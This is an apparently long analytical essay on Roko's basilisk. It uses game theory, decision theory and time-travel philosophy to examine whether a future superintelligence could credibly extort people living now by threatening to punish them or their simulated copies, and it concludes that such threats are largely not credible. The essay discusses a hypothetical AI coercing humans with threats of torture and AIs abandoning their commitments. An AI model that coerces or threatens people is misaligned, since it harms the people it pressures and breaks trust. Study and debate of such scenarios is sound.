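# Whether a future superintelligence can credibly threaten people living now

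## The threat from a future superintelligence, stated as an argument

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a superintelligence, an artificial agent far more capable than any human at almost everything. In the scenario, such an agent is created in the future and punishes people who foresaw it but did not help create it. Those people are alive now, and according to the argument, the prospect of punishment gives them a reason to help. A user named Roko published the idea on the web forum LessWrong in July 2010. It is named after the basilisk of legend, which kills with a glance, because people supposedly become targets only by learning of the threat.

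The threat from a future superintelligence resembles the story of a vengeful God casting people into hell, and many readers see it as that old story retold. West Coast Stat Views' *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (2026) treats it as nothing more. The resemblance doesn't settle whether an agent that does not exist yet could threaten anyone, which needs to be analyzed separately.

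### What Roko wrote

Roko was writing for people who gave money to reduce existential risks, the dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. The post, dated 23 July 2010, was titled "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, deleted it within hours and banned the subject, but copies survive. LessWrong's wiki reproduces part of the central passage, and RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* reproduces more of it.

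In the passage, Roko supposes that the arrival of superintelligence goes well. He warns that even then, the resulting agent "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" and gave less than their whole disposable income. To precommit is to bind oneself in advance to an act, even if carrying it out later turns out to be against one's interest.

The agent in the post is benevolent, a detail many retellings omit. It wants to exist sooner because it could do so much good. By RationalWiki's figure, more than 150,000 people die every day, so each day of delay means deaths that the agent might have prevented. A utilitarian agent, which adds up everybody's welfare and accepts harm to a few for a larger gain elsewhere, might think the suffering of some donors worthwhile. Roko granted that this would be unjust, but called it "the kind of unjust thing that is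 oh-so-very utilitarian".

The threat was also limited to people already working on existential risk, perhaps "the least generous half" of them. People who had ignored the risk would enjoy the good new world with everyone else. A donor who gave more to escape punishment would make matters worse, because that response is what makes such a threat worth issuing.

The trick in the title was Roko's proposed way to escape the threat. It relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which everything that can happen does happen in some branch of reality. A donor who buys a lottery ticket, firmly resolved to give any winnings to AI research, would therefore win in some branch and pay the debt there, while spending only the price of a ticket in this one. The rest of the argument does not depend on the trick.

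Roko wrote the post to criticize a goal that Yudkowsky had sketched for a future AI, not to appeal for donations. The goal was humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought it through better. Roko argued that an agent with this goal might blackmail the people who had worked to create it, and concluded that its builders should give it a different goal. In the comments, Roko asked for "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers". Another user objected that threats of torture were more likely to raise an angry mob than money, and Roko agreed and sided with the mob.

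Roko's argument and the popular versions of it share a conditional premise, that if people build an agent of this kind, it will threaten those who could have helped. Roko took that as a reason not to build one, while popular versions treat it as a reason to give in to the threat. In Freethought Blogs' *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), for example, the agent aims to get people to donate all their money to Yudkowsky's research institute. Roko's objection requires only an agent that would punish people, whereas the popular version also requires that those people have good reason to give in.

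### Alice and Bob

LessWrong's editors explain the post's mechanism with two agents, Alice, who lives first, and Bob, who comes later. Each knows the other's source code, the program that determines how an agent decides. Bob's program does things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she did not. Alice reads the program, predicts what Bob will do, and pays. She acts on her own prediction, so the post involves no time travel, and no message or force passes backwards from Bob to her.

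People pack umbrellas today because they expect rain tomorrow, even though tomorrow's rain has no effect on today. Unlike the rain, Bob's punishment is supposed to happen because of how expecting it affects Alice, who made her choice long before he existed. Writers on the subject call this an acausal threat, meaning one that works only because the victim predicts the threatener.

Some invented numbers make the argument easier to examine. Suppose Alice is a person living now and Bob is the later superintelligence. If Alice helps, she loses 10, and Bob gains 50 because he comes into being sooner. If she refuses, Bob can punish, in which case he loses 5 and the victim loses 100.

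| What happens | Value to Alice (or the victim) | Value to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice helps | −10 | +50 |
| Alice refuses, Bob does nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Alice refuses, Bob punishes | −100 | −5 |

The expected utility of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. The usual advice is to choose the option with the highest expected utility.

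Suppose for the moment that Alice's help is sure to be decisive, that helping makes her completely safe, and that Alice herself would be the one punished. Let *p* be the probability that refusal leads to punishment. Helping is worth −10 and refusing is worth −100*p*, so helping is better whenever *p* is above one in ten.

That is a fairly demanding threshold, because *p* is the probability that Bob exists multiplied by the probability that, if he exists, he is an agent that punishes. If Alice puts each of these at 0.5, *p* is 0.25 and she should help, but if she puts each at 0.3, *p* is 0.09 and she should not.

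But the threshold falls as the threatened harm grows. If the harm rises from 100 to a million, the threshold drops to one in a hundred thousand. West Coast Stat Views reproduces a passage from Tom Chivers's book *The AI Does Not Hate You* in which the torture lasts for billions of subjective years. Someone who accepts this way of reckoning therefore can't dismiss the scenario just by calling it far-fetched.

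The calculation also treats *p* as fixed, like the chance of rain, but Bob's reason for punishing depends on how people like Alice respond to threats.

### The seven premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Bob will probably exist, and he would rather have existed sooner.
2. Alice can speed his arrival, and she knows it.
3. Bob would punish her if she refused.
4. Alice can foresee this, and her foresight depends on its being so: if Bob were not going to punish, she would not expect him to.
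5. Giving in serves Alice better than a policy of refusing.
6. The harm falls on Alice, or on someone she has reason to care about.
7. No rival threat cancels this one.

Therefore Alice has reason to help.

Other writers divide the argument differently. Freethought Blogs counts at least four premises that hardly anyone outside LessWrong holds, and RationalWiki's contributors list about a dozen conditions. Both lists include Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, an unfinished account of rational choice on which an agent can be bound by a commitment it never had the chance to make beforehand. The theory is not among the seven premises here because it is only one possible support for the third and fourth, that Bob would punish and that Alice could tell. Bob doesn't have to be benevolent either, since the argument assumes nothing about his character except that he gains 50 by arriving early.

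The first premise gives Bob a motive, and the second gives Alice something to offer. The second is more plausible if Alice is a rich donor or a leading researcher than if she is like most of the people who have been distressed by the idea.

The first problem is with the third premise, as the table shows. By the time Bob can punish anyone, Alice has already refused, and he must choose between payoffs of 0 and −5. Forum users objected as soon as the post appeared that an agent that already exists gains nothing by spending resources to punish people for past decisions. The premise holds only if something binds Bob to an act that no longer benefits him.

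The argument depends heavily on the second half of premise 4. Suppose Alice would fear Bob whatever he was really like, say because she had read a frightening web page. Her decision to help would then not depend on whether he punishes anyone, so punishing would leave him 5 worse off and gain him nothing. A bluff would serve him just as well. Her fear has to depend on what he would actually do, as it does in LessWrong's version, where she can read his program.

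This also explains why learning of the threat is supposed to expose a person to it. Roko thought the agent would single out people who had considered the argument, because they had a better chance of modelling its mind. Freethought Blogs contrasts this with Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward and punishment are so great. Pascal's argument applies to everyone, including people who have never heard it.

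Premise 5 refers to a policy because Alice's policy can affect whether Bob threatens her. If it is already settled that Bob will punish refusal, Alice loses 10 by giving in and 100 by refusing, so giving in is better. But if she would refuse all such demands and Bob can tell, he gains nothing by threatening her, so he has no motive to do it and she ends up with 0. Theories of rational choice differ on which of these comparisons Alice should make.

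The last two premises concern who gets hurt and who else might be making threats. Bob may arrive long after Alice has died, in which case someone else must suffer the loss of 100 shown in the table, and Alice needs a reason to care about that. For every Bob, one can also imagine a second agent that punishes whoever helped him. If the two are equally likely and equally harsh, their threats cancel out, and helping Bob would leave Alice 10 worse off than not helping.

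RationalWiki points out that a long chain of conditions is less probable than any single condition in it. That is correct, and it counts against the argument. But guessing seven probabilities separately and multiplying them would be a mistake, because the premises depend on one another. If Alice does better by refusing, and Bob knows that she will refuse, then premise 5 is false and most of the motive behind premise 3 disappears too.

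Discussions of the basilisk often confuse three separate questions. The first is whether Bob would carry out the threat, which depends mainly on premise 3. The second is whether the threat gives Alice a reason to act, which depends on all seven premises. Even if Bob fully intends to carry out the threat, Alice may have no reason to help, because she cannot tell him from a bluffer or because a rival cancels out his threat. The third is whether belief in the threat influences what people do, which is a matter of psychology and could be true even if every premise were false. The essay *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* is largely about this third question. It describes a consensus on LessWrong that such extortion does not work on humans, finds the reasons offered for that view inconclusive, and considers whether knowing the argument can predictably change what a person does.

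### Three versions of the scenario

The premises leave open how Bob gets at his victim, and people tell the story in at least three ways.

In one, Bob or something he sends comes back from the future and punishes Alice during her own lifetime. Roko did not propose this, but Chivers's description of a thing that "may be blackmailing you from the future" suggests it, and people who hear only a sentence or two about the idea can easily understand it that way. Time travel would change the problem a great deal, because Bob could act directly on his own past and deliver his threat in person instead of relying on Alice to work it out.

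In another version, Bob stays in his own time and punishes a copy of Alice, a later person built to match her. The copy either has a physical body or exists in a simulation, a computer process assumed here to be conscious if the original was. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* describes a version with simulated victims as about the most common understanding of the name on LessWrong. The author at Freethought Blogs explained to commenters that Bob needs a copy because the story presumes the victim is dead by the time he takes over; otherwise he could punish the original.

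In his best-known lines, Roko describes a "living hell" for a good part of the people now reducing existential risk. The lines do not mention copies, and they read most naturally as a threat to donors who survive to see the new world. According to RationalWiki's summary, the post did involve simulations, which the agent might run first to predict what people would do and then to punish the simulated person for the predicted behaviour. If Bob arrives while Alice is still alive, premise 6 is trivially true and the other six are unchanged. If he arrives after her death, the argument depends heavily on whether the copy is Alice, or is at least someone whose pain should matter to her as her own would.

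In the remaining version, Alice cannot rule out that she is already inside one of Bob's simulations and will soon be punished if she refuses to help. Stuart Armstrong had proposed the "you might be the simulation" idea in a February 2010 LessWrong post, "The AI in a box boxes you", though RationalWiki's contributors note that Roko did not use it. As a commenter at Freethought Blogs explains the reasoning, a perfect copy makes the same decision as the original, so if the simulated Alice chooses to help, the original does too. Since Alice cannot tell which of the two she is, she should choose as though she will be the one punished.

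This removes the worry about caring for a distant copy, because the victim may be the person now deciding. But Alice must now estimate how likely she is to be simulated. There is also a problem with premise 2, because a simulated Alice cannot hasten Bob's arrival, since he must already exist to run her, and her help inside the simulation brings him nothing. Only the original Alice's choice was worth 50 to him, and she has already made it by the time the simulation runs.

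## What makes a threat credible

The third premise is that Bob would punish Alice if she refused. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a standard way to test claims about what an agent would do at a particular moment. Much of this method goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling's work on nuclear deterrence. *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) defines a threat as an assertion that, if the other party acts in a certain way, one will do what one "would manifestly prefer not to do" when the time came.

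A threat in this sense is a conditional plan to do something that would leave the person making it worse off. Schelling suggested the word "warning" for cases where the speaker would want to act anyway. A householder who tells a trespasser that she will call the police is giving a warning, because calling them serves her interests. If she says that she will shoot him, she is making a threat. Bob's punishment counts as a threat because carrying it out lowers his payoff by 5. If he enjoyed hurting people who had failed to help him, and the enjoyment was worth more than 5 to him, Alice would be facing a warning instead. Anyone making the argument would then need a reason to expect a superintelligence with that taste.

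### Solving the game backwards

Schelling gives the example of a man who threatens to blow himself and his companion to bits unless the companion closes a window. The threat is not credible, because the man would have no reason to carry it out if his companion defied him. The companion knows he won't do it unless he has somehow left himself no choice. Schelling had already explained in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that a threatener gets his way by making the threat and gains nothing by carrying it out.

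Alice and Bob are in the same position. Each has one of two plans, and the table shows the value of each combination to Alice, then to Bob. The loss of 100 is assigned to Alice on the assumption that she would be the one to suffer.

| | Bob plans to punish a refusal | Bob plans never to punish |
|---|---|---|
| Alice helps | −10, +50 | −10, +50 |
| Alice refuses | −100, −5 | 0, 0 |

Two of these combinations are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither party could do better by changing only their own plan. In one, which the basilisk argument needs, Alice helps and Bob plans to punish. Alice would do worse by refusing, and Bob would gain nothing by dropping his plan, because he never has to carry it out. In the other, Alice refuses and Bob never punishes.

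The basilisk equilibrium qualifies as a Nash equilibrium only because the definition does not depend on what Bob would actually do if Alice refused. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) explains that a Nash equilibrium requires good choices only along the path the players actually follow, so it can rest on threats that nobody would carry out. Schelling's work on credibility led the economist Reinhard Selten to a stricter test in 1965. Selten divided a game into subgames, each consisting of everything that remains to be played from some point on. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the players' plans also form an equilibrium in every subgame. Selten's *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975) explains that the purpose was to exclude plans that call for the wrong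 behaviour in subgames the players never reach.

The test works backwards from the last decision, which is Bob's, after Alice has refused. Punishing gives him −5 and doing nothing gives him 0, so he does nothing. Alice can predict this, so she compares −10 for helping with 0 for refusing, and refuses. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, she refuses and he leaves her alone.

Raising the harm to Alice from 100 to a million changes nothing in this calculation, because Bob's choice depends on what he himself would lose. A harsher punishment gives Alice more to fear if Bob would carry it out, but it gives him no more reason to do so. This corrects the expected-utility calculation, in which a large enough punishment seemed to make up for almost any improbability.

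Reducing Bob's loss from punishing doesn't make the threat credible either. Suppose he punishes only some refusals. Alice would still prefer to help if the chance of punishment were slightly above one in ten, and Bob's average loss per refusal would fall from 5 to a little over 0.5. If the harm to Alice were a million, a chance just above one in 100,000 would be enough, and his average loss would be about 0.00005. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* proposes something similar, a superintelligence that arranges to torture people only in universes with certain improbable, randomly distributed features. Schelling recommended threats of this kind to governments, partly because a threat is easier to believe when the expected loss from carrying it out is smaller. But once Alice has refused, even a loss of 0.00005 is a reason not to punish, because Bob gains nothing by it. The essay argues that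 the superintelligence should accept the loss because it exists in more worlds if people fear it. Punishing cannot cause that gain, and whether Bob should count it anyway depends on his decision theory.

Backward reasoning shows only that Bob has no reason to punish Alice for the sake of his arrival date. He could still have another motive, and if punishing her takes very little of his resources, almost any motive would be enough for him to do it.

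Yudkowsky made the same objection in a 2014 Reddit comment, which LessWrong's page on *Roko's basilisk* reproduces. He wrote that the "most blatant obstacle" to the scenario is that the superintelligence would have no incentive to follow through. He added that this objection comes from causal decision theory, the view that one should choose the act with the best effects, and that other theories challenge it.

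### How a commitment would reverse the result

Bob's threat is not credible because he can still choose whether to carry it out after Alice refuses. If he could commit himself to carrying it out, and Alice could see that he had, she would comply.

Schelling explained the principle with a man who wants to pay only $16,000 for a house, though the seller knows it is worth $20,000 to him. Insisting that he won't go higher is unlikely to work, since he obviously would. But suppose he makes a legally enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, the house would then cost him $22,000 in all, more than it is worth to him. Once the seller sees the bet, he can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

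Bob could do the same by putting up a stake of 6 that he would lose if he let a refusal go unpunished. If Alice refused, he would get −5 for punishing her and −6 for doing nothing, so he would punish her. Alice would foresee this and help, since −10 is better than −100. Bob would then collect his 50 and keep his stake without hurting anyone. Because a threatener who is certain to punish seldom has to do so, even people who dislike carrying out threats may want to bind themselves.

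A commitment must be hard to undo. Schelling noted that the seller might pay the third party to cancel the bet, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences observes that commitments that are easy to reverse win few concessions. A general's threat to fight is more credible if he has burned the bridges behind his own troops. The other side must also know about the commitment before choosing. In the Academy's example, two countries dispute a territory, and one commits itself to mobilize its forces if and only if the other does. The second country sees this before it decides, and neither mobilizes. If the second country had already occupied the territory, the same commitment would have come too late to deter it.

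Bob's commitment always comes too late. He wants to have arrived sooner, but he can't commit himself to anything until he arrives, and by then no commitment can change the date. Schelling advised people who expect a threat to act before anyone can make it, because the threatener then has no motive to commit himself to retaliation. Alice doesn't need to hurry to follow this advice, because everything she does to help or hinder Bob's creation comes before he exists.

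Roko does not address this difficulty in writing that the agent "may have precommitted" to punish. Someone would have had to make the commitment by 2010 for it to influence a donor that year, and Bob could not have done so.

A superintelligence's builders could try to make the threat on its behalf. Schelling pointed out that a threatener can delegate a threat to an agent who has his own reasons to carry it out. A group of engineers might announce that they are building a machine designed to punish everyone who refused to fund them. That would be extortion by living people, and the police could deal with them. If they built the machine, though, premise 3 might be true of it. Roko's original conclusion, that people should not build such an agent, applies here even if the machine makes no threats from the future.

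The engineers would have to ensure that the machine kept this purpose as it became far more capable than they were. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a young AI cannot necessarily bind the superintelligence it grows into. Most adults don't feel obliged to keep promises they made at the age of four. The argument is about promises to treat humanity well, but it applies to threats too, because both are commitments to do something later that the machine would otherwise have reason to avoid. If the argument is right, people who hope to secure good treatment from a superintelligence by making a deal with it have a serious problem, and so do people who hope to make it carry out their threats.

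Alice would also have to see that the design would last. A threatener who can already reach the victim can carry out a small part of the punishment as a sample. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that this is impossible when the threat can be executed only in the distant future, and that commitment is then hard to demonstrate.

### Intending to do what one will have no reason to do

A commitment device works by changing the threatener's later choices. Perhaps Bob could do without one and punish simply because he has made up his mind to. The philosopher Gregory Kavka invented a puzzle in 1983 that makes this look harder than it sounds.

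A billionaire offers you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting damage. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you really intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. The money will arrive hours before you are due to drink the toxin, and you may change your mind once you have it.

In Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire offers you a million dollars if tonight you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. Whether you get the money will be settled before you would drink, and drinking will only make you ill. You know this tonight, so you know that you won't drink. Kavka concluded that a rational person could not intend to drink the toxin, because one can't intend to do what one knows one will not do. Pretending or hoping isn't enough, since the billionaire pays only for a real intention.

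David Gauthier, another philosopher, thought that a rational person could collect the money. He thought that someone who sincerely intends at midnight to drink should then do whatever makes her life go best while remaining consistent with that intention, which means drinking. If the money is worth 100 to her and the illness subtracts 10, she ends up with 90, while someone who can't form the intention gets nothing.

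Intending to punish is like intending to drink the toxin, because the benefit comes from the intention and the act itself is a pure loss. If Kavka is right, Bob could not threaten Alice by resolve alone even if he were alive while she was deciding. Gauthier's view is more favourable to threats, but it gives the basilisk little support. The person who drinks the toxin is carrying out a plan that has already earned her a million dollars, whereas by the time Bob faces a refusal, his plan has failed and gained him nothing. Bob also has no equivalent of midnight, because an intention to punish could have benefited him only before Alice chose, when he did not yet exist.

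### Why people carry out old threats

People do punish each other for things that are long past, even when they lose something by doing so, and others are often right to expect it. For example, an exiled prince might vow that once he is crowned, he will punish every noble who did not back him. By the day of his coronation, the war is over. Executing a neutral duke won't make him king any sooner, and he will lose money, soldiers and goodwill by doing it. A prudent noble might well take the vow seriously anyway, although the reasoning used for Bob implies that the nobles should ignore it.

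The new king has a reason to punish the duke because he will need obedience for the rest of his reign. If he lets the duke off, other nobles may conclude that they can ignore his later vows too. In Schelling's account, a threatener in this position makes his threat credible by pointing to how carrying it out will help his future threats. Suppose Bob expected to make one more demand, also worth 50 to him. Punishing Alice would lose him 5, so it would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of compliance with the later demand by more than 10 percentage points. That is a low threshold, so reputation is the strongest ordinary reason to think Bob might punish her.

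Schelling stressed, however, that people can stake their reputation only where others will learn both what they demanded and what happened afterwards. The pretender announced his vow to the nobles and will punish the duke in front of them. Bob announced nothing, and if he torments a copy of Alice in a private simulation, nobody else will know, so his reputation will not change. He could publicize it, but it is unclear whom he would be trying to impress.

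The punishment could be meant to influence the people alive when it is carried out. A superintelligence with secure control over them would hardly need their obedience, and one that did need it could threaten them directly and punish those who disobeyed. Punishing people who failed to guess its wishes before it existed would be a poor way to teach anyone to follow instructions. Schelling observed that a threat of destruction may work only if it comes with an implied promise to spare those who comply. An agent that punished people for ignoring demands it had never made would give others reason to doubt that promise.

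Other powerful agents might be a more plausible audience. *Factors of extortion scenarios* acknowledges that carrying out a threat can win fear and respect, as it does for the mafia, and can make later threats more credible. But doing so also marks the threatener as uncooperative, which makes others less willing to trade with him. The essay's tentative conclusion is that the net effect is bad for the threatener in most cases. Even if that is wrong, an agent that wanted to look ruthless to its equals could find more relevant victims than Alice.

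The king may also have to deal with the same nobles repeatedly. This makes it worthwhile to punish one act of defiance to discourage the next. The prospect of future dealings also leads people to keep many bargains that either side could gain by breaking once. Bob comes into existence only once, so although he may want other things from Alice if she is still alive, he will never again need her help to come into existence.

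Anger can also make a threat credible. A king who hates the duke may execute him whatever the consequences, and a man known for his temper can credibly make threats that a calmer man can't. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences says that the anger and outrage that build up against an unrelenting opponent help make threats credible. Schelling thought that a threatener might pretend to be vengeful, but that this was easiest for people who really were.

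It is hard to know whether a superintelligence would have anything like a temper. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* discusses the related case of honour. People benefit from a reputation for keeping their word, but the benefit comes far in the future, and a general dislike of cheating was easier to evolve than a habit of keeping promises only when reputation was at stake. Vengefulness may well have a similar history. AI systems come about by a different process, so there is no particular reason to expect the same shortcut in them. The book's website accepts that weaker systems trained to talk like honourable people may keep deals. It predicts that this will stop being true at the level of superintelligence, though that forecast could be mistaken. A machine trained on human writing might also pick up human resentments. To make the basilisk's threat credible, it would have to resent people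 specifically for failing to help create it, and hold to that resentment even against its own interests.

Law is the most dependable source of late punishment. Courts convict people decades after a crime, and the judge gains nothing from the sentence beyond a salary. But a legislature passed the law before the offence, anyone could read it, and the institutions that enforce it existed the whole time. A criminal code is therefore a kind of commitment that Bob can't make. No law now requires anyone to help build a superintelligence, and if Bob passed one after taking power, it would be too late to influence Alice. Legal institutions that could still restrain Bob would be more likely to stop him than to help him. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that the prospect of prosecution is one of the main reasons extortion is fairly rare.

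The pretender is alive when the nobles choose sides, they can hear his vow, and he will need their obedience later. Bob lacks the first two advantages by definition, and he probably loses the third as his power grows. Even human rulers stop keeping old promises when they no longer need anyone's cooperation. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* mentions the many who betrayed their backers after rising to power. A king that secure might neither reward his friends nor punish his enemies, since he would have to give something up to do either.

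### The bear and the honey

An unattributed illustration compares Bob with a bear. A bear that smells honey in a hiker's pack and comes to take it is dangerous, but it makes no threat, because it would come whether or not the hiker knew anything about bears. A trailhead sign telling people to leave their honey at home would be a warning in Schelling's sense.

Suppose the hiker brings no honey and the bear goes hungry. Mauling the hiker for this a year later would gain the bear nothing, because it couldn't change what the hiker did. It would also use up energy and risk injury. Feeding the bear, however, teaches it to come back for more.

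Comparing Bob to a bear works well for the late mauling, which is as useless to the bear as late punishment is to Bob. It works less well for the feeding. A bear that eats honey on a trail learns to return there, but Alice's help can't train Bob before he exists, and he arrives only once, so he can't come back for more. He might read about her generosity afterwards, but by then he would already have what he wanted from it.

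Bears could also profit from a bad temper without planning to. If they regularly mauled hikers who had once come without honey, hikers who knew this would carry honey, and the bad-tempered bears would eat well and leave more cubs. Over many generations, this could make the threat credible. Bob has no ancestors that benefited from punishing people for not creating them.

The biggest difference is that a bear doesn't know that hikers are predicting what it will do. Bob could know that Alice was trying to predict him and take that into account in deciding whether to punish her. Causal decision theory implies that her prediction is irrelevant to his decision because it is already in the past, but some rival theories imply that it can be relevant.

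## If the superintelligence could travel back in time

Backward reasoning counts against Bob's threat because he arrives after Alice has made her choice. If he could travel or send a message into the past, he could act before she chose.

Suppose Bob's builders switch him on in 2060, and he later makes a time machine, travels to 2026 and tells Alice to help or suffer. What he could gain depends on whether there is one history or several.

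### One timeline

The philosopher David Lewis argued in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (1976) that travel into the past is consistent even if there is only one timeline. He distinguished external time, which is time itself, from a traveller's personal time, which is roughly what the traveller's watch measures. Bob's visit comes 34 years before his creation in external time, but after it in his personal time. Lewis compared this to a winding mountain railway, where a place two miles east may be nine miles down the line.

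Lewis's main example is Tim, who hates his grandfather and goes back to 1921 to shoot him. Grandfather died in bed in 1957. Tim has a fine rifle, a clear view and plenty of practice, so in one sense he can kill Grandfather. In another sense he can't, because Grandfather survived 1921 and there is only one 1921. Lewis accepted both statements. Saying that someone can do something means that it is compatible with certain facts, and the two statements take different facts into account. Tim will fail for some ordinary reason, such as a sudden noise or a loss of nerve.

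On this view, a traveller can affect the past but can't change it. Tim's visit may have many effects, but they were always part of 1921. Lewis pointed out that nobody changes the future either, in the sense of replacing one actual future with another. People can only make things different from how they would have been otherwise. *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (Wasserman 2026), a review written for the fiftieth anniversary of Lewis's paper, describes travellers as people who "help to bring about the history that was".

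Physicists have a similar rule, the self-consistency principle, associated with Igor Novikov. *Self-existing objects and auto-generated information in chronology-violating space-times* gives a 1990 version, under which an event can happen in one place only if it is part of a solution to the laws of physics that is consistent everywhere. According to *Life on a closed timelike curve* (2024), this has to be added to classical physics as an extra constraint but holds automatically in quantum theory.

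Some philosophers think Lewis left the puzzle unsolved. Loewenstein (2026) argues that logic can rule out Grandfather both living and dying, but that it shouldn't be able to determine which of the two happens. Yet if Tim keeps trying, something has to go wrong every time, and logic can't make him slip on a banana peel. If this objection succeeds, travel into the past on a single timeline may be impossible, in which case Bob could not make his visit.

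### A Bob who helps to cause himself

If Lewis is right, Bob can't use the trip to move his creation from 2060 to 2050. Those years happen only once, and the history that produced him in 2060 already included his visit and whatever Alice did in response.

His visit might still be part of why he was ready by 2060. Suppose that without it Alice would have done nothing, and Bob would have appeared in 2090 or not at all. Then his threat caused her to help, her help led to his creation, and he went back and made the threat. This is a causal loop, a chain of causes that leads back to its own beginning.

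In Lewis's example, a man learns how to build a time machine from his older self, who knows only because he remembers the conversation. Nobody invented the machine, and although each step has an explanation, the loop as a whole has none. Lewis found this strange but not impossible, since many people accept that the Big Bang or the decay of a radioactive atom has no explanation. Bob could set up a similar loop by giving Alice his own source code for his builders to use.

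Such a loop is consistent, but that does not make it likely. A history in which nobody visits Alice, she does nothing, and nobody ever builds Bob is also consistent. Nothing in Lewis's argument favours the loop over this history.

A common objection is that the loop makes the threat pointless. Bob already exists when he sets out, and staying at home wouldn't undo that. Alice could similarly reason that if Bob has come from 2060, somebody must build him, so he doesn't need her help.

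But an act can be worth doing even if it was always going to happen. Suppose a reliable visitor from next year tells a patient that she will recover. She would be foolish to cancel her operation, because the operation may be the reason she recovers. Lewis thought fatalists make this kind of mistake by treating facts about the future as if they were past facts that limit what people can do now. If Bob had stayed at home, Alice would not have heard the threat, and he would have appeared later or never. So he has a reason to go, even though he was always going to.

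This assumes that we can make sense of what would have happened if he had stayed. Wasserman tests Lewis's theory of such claims on Marty, the hero of *Back to the Future*, who drives a time machine from 1985 to 1955. The theory implies that if Marty had not made the trip, nobody would have appeared in 1955, because an exact duplicate could appear from nowhere only through an enormous violation of the laws of nature. But a single electron could appear with only a tiny violation, so the theory implies that an electron sent back to 1955 would have appeared there even if it had not been sent. Wasserman regards this as a fault in Lewis's theory of causation, since the size of a traveller shouldn't matter. A one-particle message from Bob would raise the same problem.

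Bob also needs the threat to have helped bring him into existence. If his records show that Alice refused and other people built him, he has nothing to gain by threatening her. If they show that she helped out of fear, he might go back simply because he knows he did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Time Travel* (2013) describes a similar case, in which a man punches his younger self because he remembers being punched by a strange visitor.

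Alice's reason for giving in is simpler, because it never depended on whether she wanted Bob to exist. She wants to avoid losing 100, and if Bob has travelled back to her time, he can hurt her whether or not he needs her help. But if his existence depends on something she has yet to do, he won't kill her before she does it, just as Tim won't kill Grandfather.

She might try to stop anyone from ever building him. On a single timeline she would fail, and so would everybody else who tried. If thousands of people resolved to sabotage any superintelligence that threatened them from the future, a history with such a visit would need many mishaps to stop them all. The philosopher Paul Horwich argued in 1987 that time travel is extremely unlikely because it would require coincidences like these. Critics replied that if time travel does occur, we should expect such coincidences, so calling them improbable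 assumes that it doesn't. Price (2026) once sided with Horwich but accepts this reply in *Lewis and the Price of Time Travel*. He still finds time travel highly implausible, because theories that allow causal loops have very odd consequences and, so far, too few advantages to make up for them.

### Branching timelines

Time may instead have branches. Lewis considered a version of the story in which Tim leaves a branch where Grandfather lives and arrives in another, where he kills Grandfather. This prevents Tim's birth in the second branch but leaves the first unchanged.

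The physicist David Deutsch (1991) argued that the paradoxical constraints of classical time loops do not arise in quantum mechanics. He and the philosopher Michael Lockwood later defended time travel using the many-worlds interpretation, which Roko's lottery trick also relied on. Sider (1997), in *A New Grandfather Paradox?*, disputes their claim that time travel is possible only under such a theory. Dunlap (2015), in *The Metaphysics of D-CTCs*, argues that Deutsch's model needs a different kind of parallel world from those in the standard many-worlds theory. A person could therefore accept many worlds without accepting that Bob can travel between them.

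Suppose Bob can travel back in time. He leaves the branch where his builders switched him on in 2060 and arrives on another branch in 2026. The Alice he meets there gives in, and with her help, people on that branch switch on a second Bob in 2045. The first Bob was still created in 2060, so the gain of 50 goes to the second Bob.

If the superintelligence wants only to have existed sooner, travelling back does not achieve that. If it is like the benevolent agent in Roko's post, it may want to save people on the second branch. About 150,000 people die every day, so a fifteen-year delay means about 800 million deaths, which could give it a strong motive to go. But this motive differs from the one in premise 1, and the superintelligence could act on it only if it cared about a world other than the one that produced it.

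### What a visit would do to the threat

On either picture, a visit would turn an acausal threat into an ordinary one. Alice would not have to work out what an agent decades away might decide, because Bob could tell her. She could test his claim to come from the future by asking him to predict next week's earthquakes. He could hurt her a little and promise to stop when she cooperated, so punishment would be useful to him while she could still help.

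He could also punish her in front of other people whose help he wanted, which would give him a reputation worth protecting. He would then have most of what makes human threats credible, and Alice would be in a similar position to anyone facing a powerful extortionist.

However, a Bob who can come to 2026 in person needs Alice much less, since he wanted to be around sooner and now he is. If he brought his abilities with him, he could immediately start on whatever he wanted the extra years for. If he can only send messages, he still needs her help, but he can't enforce his demands unless someone in 2026 is willing to hurt her for him, or can be hired or tricked into doing it.

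### Why the absence of visitors matters

Physicists do not know whether travel into the past is possible. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, allows closed timelike curves, paths through space and time that would take a traveller back to an earlier point in their own life. *Closed Timelike Curves from a Vacuum Traveling Wave* (Xavier, 2026) describes a new solution of Einstein's equations in which such curves develop from initial conditions that satisfy the usual requirements on energy. The paper does not identify a source for the wave the solution needs, and it is not known whether the result would be stable. Xavier expects a definitive answer only from a full theory of quantum gravity.

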